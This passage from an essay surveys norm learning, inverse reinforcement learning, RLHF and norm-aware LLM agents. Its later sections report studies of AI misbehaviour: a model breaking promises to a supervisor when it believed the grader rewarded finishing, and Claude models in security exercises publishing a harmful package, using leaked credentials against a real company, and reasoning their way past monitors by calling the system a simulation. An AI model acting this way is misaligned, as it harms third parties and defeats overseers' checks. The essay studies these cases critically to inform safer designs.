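Both approaches have the problem that different explanations can fit the same behaviour. The 2016 paper gives an example with two routes from a start to a goal, where banning one has the same effect as requiring the other. In the station example, "never use the garden" and "always use the road" would have equal odds however many travellers the observer watched. If the city then opened a third route, travellers could use it under the ban but not under the requirement.

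Rewards are at least as ambiguous. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) noted that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives simple examples. If every action earns the same reward, all behaviour is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Doubling every reward also leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the ambiguity is harmless when all the plausible rewards lead to the same outcome in the application at hand. The ambiguity between the two station norms is likewise harmless until the third route opens. Norms have an advantage here because the learner can show a person both rules and ask which one is meant.

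Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems*, build on the 2016 paper and combine rewards with norms. Each simulated agent gets its own reward from eating apples and assumes that everybody shares some set of norms, such as cleaning a polluted river. When an agent acts against its own interest, others can take this as a sign of a norm. A newcomer that watched three experienced agents learned most of their five norms within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error had needed millions of steps.

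But it also learned many norms that didn't exist. By the end it had adopted 83 per cent of the real norms, on average, but only 32 per cent of the norms it adopted were real. Some of the extras overlapped with real ones. Others came from mistaking circumstances for rules. For example, newcomers inferred a ban on moving when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty, because the others cleaned it so regularly that it never got that dirty. Newcomers also tended to miss a real duty to pay the cleaner, because the agents who owed the payment had trouble catching up with the cleaner.

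### Learning from people's judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses what people say about a model's outputs rather than what they do. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good example answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. In one of the survey's examples, asked about South Africa's president, a person preferred an answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources to one that said only "Jacob Zuma". Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption is that

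$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

The probability is one half when the scores are equal and about 73 per cent with a lead of 1. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it, and the comparisons don't measure how good an answer is in absolute terms.

In the third stage, developers train the language model to maximise the score of its answers minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Without the penalty, the model may learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model. In practice, developers keep updating the comparisons and reward models, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as an ongoing process rather than a single algorithm.

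| | Norm identification | IRL | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it learns | Rules in a formal language | A reward function | A reward model, and a language model trained on its scores |
| Evidence | Agents' choices, and sometimes sanctions | Demonstrations | People's comparisons of answers |
| What the designer supplies | The norm language, the possible plans or moves, an estimate of compliance | States, actions and their effects | Example answers, prompts, instructions for the people comparing |
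| Can people read and edit the result? | Yes, one rule at a time | Partly, if the reward uses a few named features | Not directly; developers change it with new data and more training |

Norm identification gives the most readable result but has worked on by far the narrowest range of problems. Cranefield's methods have worked on a 35-point graph and on blocks on a table, while RLHF shapes models that answer almost any request in ordinary language. Nobody could list the possible plans in that setting.

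A trained model can also behave well for the wrong reason. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

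The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, and its grader was not a reward model trained on human comparisons, so we can't infer from the result how often models that have been through RLHF behave this way. But RLHF also trains a model against a grader, and as long as the grader rewards honesty, a model that aims for honesty and one that aims for a high score behave the same way. Cranefield's methods would also have difficulty telling them apart. An observer who saw the score-seeking model keep its promises would infer a promise-keeping norm, and that inference would fail as soon as the model predicted that the grader would reward something else.

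### Common behaviour may be wrong

Even a perfect norm learner would find only the norms a group has. If everyone in an office shares passwords, it will learn that sharing passwords is normal, and perhaps that refusing is a violation. Cranefield and Dhiman describe their task as identifying prevalent norms, so this isn't a failure by their own standard, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the method for alignment. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes that the norms in this field "need not be moral or reflect human values", and that researchers who want moral agents typically just stipulate that their chosen norms are moral.

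IRL has the same problem, since it also learns from what people do. RLHF avoids some of it, because a person who shares passwords may still mark down an answer that recommends doing so. But the people who compare answers can have the same blind spots. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn that if most of these raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a model trained on their choices will almost certainly cause harm.

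One response is to give the learner an ethical principle as well. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) does this with ideas from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements largely by how the worst-off fare. In its simulations, societies of agents with the principle had higher total welfare than societies without it, and their worst-off members did better. But someone had to choose Rawls, so the method shares top-down machine ethics' problem of deciding which principles are right.

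Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who accept that many social norms are oppressive, argue that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant, which includes refusing to harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that RLHF already works partly like this, because the people comparing answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. Their choices are therefore evidence about a standard for assistants rather than their personal wishes.

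On this view, the staff, their managers and the customers whose data is at risk would have to agree on a rule for how the office's IT assistant should handle passwords, because the office's habits don't settle the question. I think this is the right reply to the objection, though it leaves open who takes part in the negotiation and what happens when they can't agree. It also gives norm identification a more modest use, which suits its readable output. It can produce a draft list of the rules a group seems to follow, so that people can decide which ones a machine should follow too.

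## Using explicit norms in agents built on language models

The norm language in the block-clearing test had no term for a person's hands. In *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield concede that this is a general weakness of traditional agents, which often rely on "brittle symbolic reasoning" and work only in specific environments. Large language models have learned a great deal about hands, children and manners from their training text, and people can state norms to them in ordinary language. Savarimuthu and his co-authors therefore propose giving norms to LLM agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and uses tools.

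### The 2024 proposal

Their design extends a common type of LLM agent that has a memory, a planning module and an action module. To discover norms, the agent can ask a general-purpose model what people expect in a given setting. If the setting has unusual norms, developers can fine-tune the model (train it further) on human-labelled examples. Fine-tuning leaves the agent with a fixed set of norms, so the planning module also detects sanctions, such as somebody telling the agent off, and infers the norm that prompted them. The agent saves each new norm in memory, so the model doesn't have to be trained again.

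When the agent has to act, it queries the model about which norms apply and whether its intended action would violate any. The action module then selects an action that conforms to the norms. An agent could apply familiar norms straight from memory and consult the model only about new ones, much as people offer a greeting without thinking but reason slowly about unfamiliar situations.

The paper's example is Rosie, a robot looking after a child under three. The child asks for a large pair of scissors to cut up paper and colour the pieces. Rosie has some general norms, but they don't specify how they apply to every object in the house. Rosie queries its language model, which developers have trained on childcare scenarios, to check whether fetching the scissors would violate a norm, and the model finds two violations. Rosie then requests an alternative that still lets the child cut paper, and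 the model suggests safety scissors, if the mother agrees. Rosie tells the child, asks the mother, fetches the safety scissors and stores the new, more specific norms for next time.

A purely rule-based robot would have needed a programmer to think of scissors in advance. But Rosie's stored norms are only as good as the model's answers. If the model had wrongly concluded that large scissors are fine whenever a parent is at home, Rosie would have saved that too, and would have had no reason to query the model again. The mother could at least read and delete the entry, which she could not do with a norm encoded in the model's weights.

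Savarimuthu and his co-authors list five challenges. Agent platforms need a way to translate between the model's sentences and the program's own beliefs and actions. The models sometimes make up facts, and they reason less well than people. Training and running them is expensive. Data about particular professions and cultures is scarce, and models do worse in less widely used languages. The last challenge is ethical and includes privacy, bias and some researchers' objection to using AI for moral reasoning at all.

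The remark about weak reasoning is now mostly out of date. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes single Claude models working on security exercises for roughly 10 to 34 hours without human input. One of them opened an email account, published software and used leaked credentials to enter a database. A model that can do this can surely work out that a toddler should not have large scissors. But the exercises also showed that such a model may still apply a rule badly when the rule gets in the way of its task.

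### What the group's experiments measured

Cranefield's group has published four small experiments on language models, all using models that newer ones have since surpassed. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could serve as an expectation monitor. The researchers generated 80 stories about a family of four, each with 6 to 30 events, such as Emily moving a tomato to a white crate. Three models judged each story against ten household norms, such as not entering an occupied bathroom. Three people also judged each story, and their majority answer served as the standard.

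| Checker | Accuracy | Violations missed | False alarms among compliant cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58% | 81% | 32% |
| Mixtral | 81% | Not reported | Not reported |
| ChatGPT-4 | 86% | 51% | 4% |
| Always answering "no violation" | about 79% | 100% | 0% |

The last row is not in the paper, but the reported error rates imply that people saw a violation in about 21 per cent of cases. A checker that never reported a violation would have been right about 79 per cent of the time, which makes ChatGPT-4's 86 per cent less impressive. ChatGPT-4 raised few false alarms but missed half of the violations that people saw. In some of these misses it may have answered "cannot be determined", which He and colleagues counted as "no".

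ChatGPT-4 judged every bathroom case correctly, but only 62.5 per cent of the cases about a rule that most fruit and vegetables belong in the refrigerator. Cranefield and his colleagues suspect that this rule clashed with common knowledge about which vegetables people refrigerate. If they are right, the model sometimes followed general custom over the family's stated rule, which is worrying in a monitor. They did not compare the models with a logic-based monitor. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can recognise violations by others, not that it would avoid committing them itself.

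Two of the papers concern trust. In one, *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) used a theory by Castelfranchi and Falcone, in which trusting someone means believing that they are willing and able to do what you need and pose no threat. Four models answered questions about trust in five invented conversations between a professor and a prospective doctoral student, who misses deadlines and eventually leaves for a job in industry. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how well it matched Debnath's own. After the missed deadlines, GPT-4o's answer about the overall level of trust scored 3, but its answer about how secure the two people felt scored 1. In another conversation, it wrongly reported that the professor had asked for a clear methodology.

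The researchers also had models play one of the parts and plan how to win the other person's trust. Playing a new professor recruiting a student, GPT-4o proposed replying warmly, describing her expertise, helping with the application and meeting by video. The test measures whether a model knows how to gain trust, a skill that a dishonest agent would need as much as an honest one.

Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, examined how a language model represents trust internally. They had GPT-4o write 100 one-line stories in which Katherine trusts her colleague Alice and 100 in which she does not. They then ran the stories through a small open model, GPT-J-6B, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They subtracted the average activations for the second set from the average for the first to get a direction that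 represents trust. They found directions for related concepts, such as competence, in the same way and compared each with the trust direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites.

They then compared the model's representation of trust with the concepts in five theories of trust. Castelfranchi's theory had the highest average similarity, 0.73, followed by Marsh's at 0.70. Eight of Castelfranchi's ten concepts scored above a threshold of 0.6, the most of any theory, but this count favours theories with more concepts. McKnight's had a slightly higher proportion, with five of six. The similarity between trust and risk was −0.85, although Mayer's theory treats willingness to take risks as part of trust. "Alignment" in the title refers to this kind of resemblance, so a model could represent trust exactly as Castelfranchi describes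 it and still deceive its users.

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, came closer to observing conduct. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B ate in two groups of four, and each group split its bill. Each agent ordered a budget or a premium meal and then decided whether to scold others. The prompts assigned one of four strategies. Moralists, for example, ordered the budget meal and scolded both those who ordered the premium one and those who failed to scold them. Reluctant cooperators ordered the premium meal until somebody scolded them. After each meal, an agent with payoff $\pi_A$ compared itself with a randomly chosen agent with payoff $\pi_B$, and copied that agent's strategy with probability

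$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pi_B-\pi_A)}}$$

If the other agent was ahead by 2, for instance, the chance of copying was about 88 per cent.

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran six simulations of ten rounds, one for each combination of two starting populations and three penalty settings. When they let the model choose the penalties, the reluctant cooperators took over both populations. When the penalty for being scolded was three or six times the penalty for scolding, the reluctant cooperators died out. With only one run per combination, chance may have affected these results, and the researchers call for more systematic tests. The agents always ordered as their strategies required, but the prompts had told them what to do, and a formula determined when they changed strategy. The experiment shows that the model followed instructions in a game, which is little evidence of how an agent with real tools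 and a goal of its own would behave.

### Training on written principles

AI companies also write norms in ordinary language and use them to train models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and describes its own role in training as crucial. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. The constitution therefore partly fills the role of human comparisons in RLHF. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec.

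Anthropic's reason for rewriting the constitution resembles the 2024 complaint about symbolic agents, since rules written in English can also be brittle. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Claude struggled to apply the original May 2023 guidelines to new situations. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Mor, Abend and colleagues note that the new 84-page document is written mainly for Claude and explains the reasons for its values. Azar adds that it retains some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons.

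Despite their name, these hard constraints are norms in the sense used here. Training on them should make violations less likely, but violations remain possible, whereas a market's software can prevent one by rejecting a bid. Anyone can read the constitution and object to what it requires, which is also one of the main advantages of Cranefield's norms. However, the model interprets the words in each case, and no proof connects the text to the model's behaviour. Dennis and Fisher could check every combination of landing sites for their aircraft because the policy had to cover only a handful. A constitution has to cover almost any request a person might make, and nobody knows how to check that exhaustively.

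### Dividing the work

A hybrid agent could use a language model to interpret situations and a symbolic layer to hold the norms, check each proposed action and record the reasons. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) argue for a similar arrangement, in which developers start with a traditional agent and use language models for specific parts, such as the practical details of a complex action. The agent then checks that the result is what it expected.

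Dignum and Dignum give the example of an LLM agent that has to arrange a meeting with somebody who turns out to be unavailable, and books a meeting with somebody else. An agent with the explicit goal of meeting the original person would reject the booking. They consider a wrong action worse than no action, because other agents may build on it before the user notices, and somebody then has to undo all the steps that followed. They support their case with examples like this one and report no experiments.

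In the scissors case, the model might report that the person asking is under three, the object is sharp, and no parent has agreed. The symbolic layer would hold a rule against giving sharp objects to a child under three without a parent's agreement, and given those facts it would block the action every time. But if the model gets each of the three facts right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all three right only about 86 per cent of the time (0.95³). The rule would then fail to apply on about one occasion in seven, even though the logic is correct.

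After such a failure, the record would help the mother see that the robot had a suitable rule, and that it handed over the scissors because the model had reported her consent. She would still not know why the model had reported it.

Exceptions are harder to handle. Dignum and Dignum warn against turning norms into simple constraints, since everyone accepts that a man will speed to get his partner to hospital when she is about to give birth. They argue that violations are too rare and varied for language models to learn easily from data. A symbolic layer therefore needs exceptions and a way to decide when they apply. If the language model decides, it can release itself from any rule by reporting an emergency. A designer could require a person's approval for exceptions that might cause serious harm, but in a real emergency there may be no time to ask.

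### When the model misjudges the facts

Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A rule such as "never attack a real system" helps in this situation only if the agent accepts that the system is real.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout its written reasoning, the model described its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same outputs to separate copies of the model without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to treat the outputs as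 signs of a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified what it was doing. A symbolic layer that relied on this model for its facts would have recorded the target as simulated and approved the attack.

Factual mistakes were only part of the problem. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. The company was reachable from the exercise network and shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

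A symbolic layer would have been useful in the Opus 4.7 case. The model had correctly identified the system as real, so a rule requiring recorded authorisation for any attack on a real system would have applied. An assumption about the scope of the exercise could not have satisfied that rule.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that their environment was a simulation. This time they were right, so it is hard to tell how they would behave on a real network.

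Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Monitors that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have stopped two of the three. Neither kind of monitor checks formal rules, but the first result shows a risk for any hybrid design, since a checker that gets its facts from the model it is checking can repeat the model's mistakes. Where possible, the symbolic layer should get its facts from another source, such as a network log or the mother's own reply.

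Independent facts can also be wrong. The people who set up the exercises believed that the models had no internet access. If they had given a BDI agent the belief "this environment is a simulation", the agent could have followed its rules perfectly and still attacked a real company. A list of permitted network addresses would have been safer, because it works whether or not anyone thinks the network is real. But somebody would have had to write it, and none of the prompts stated which systems the exercise covered. Such a list is a hard constraint, so it suits network access but not a norm like "do not mislead the user", which requires judging each message.
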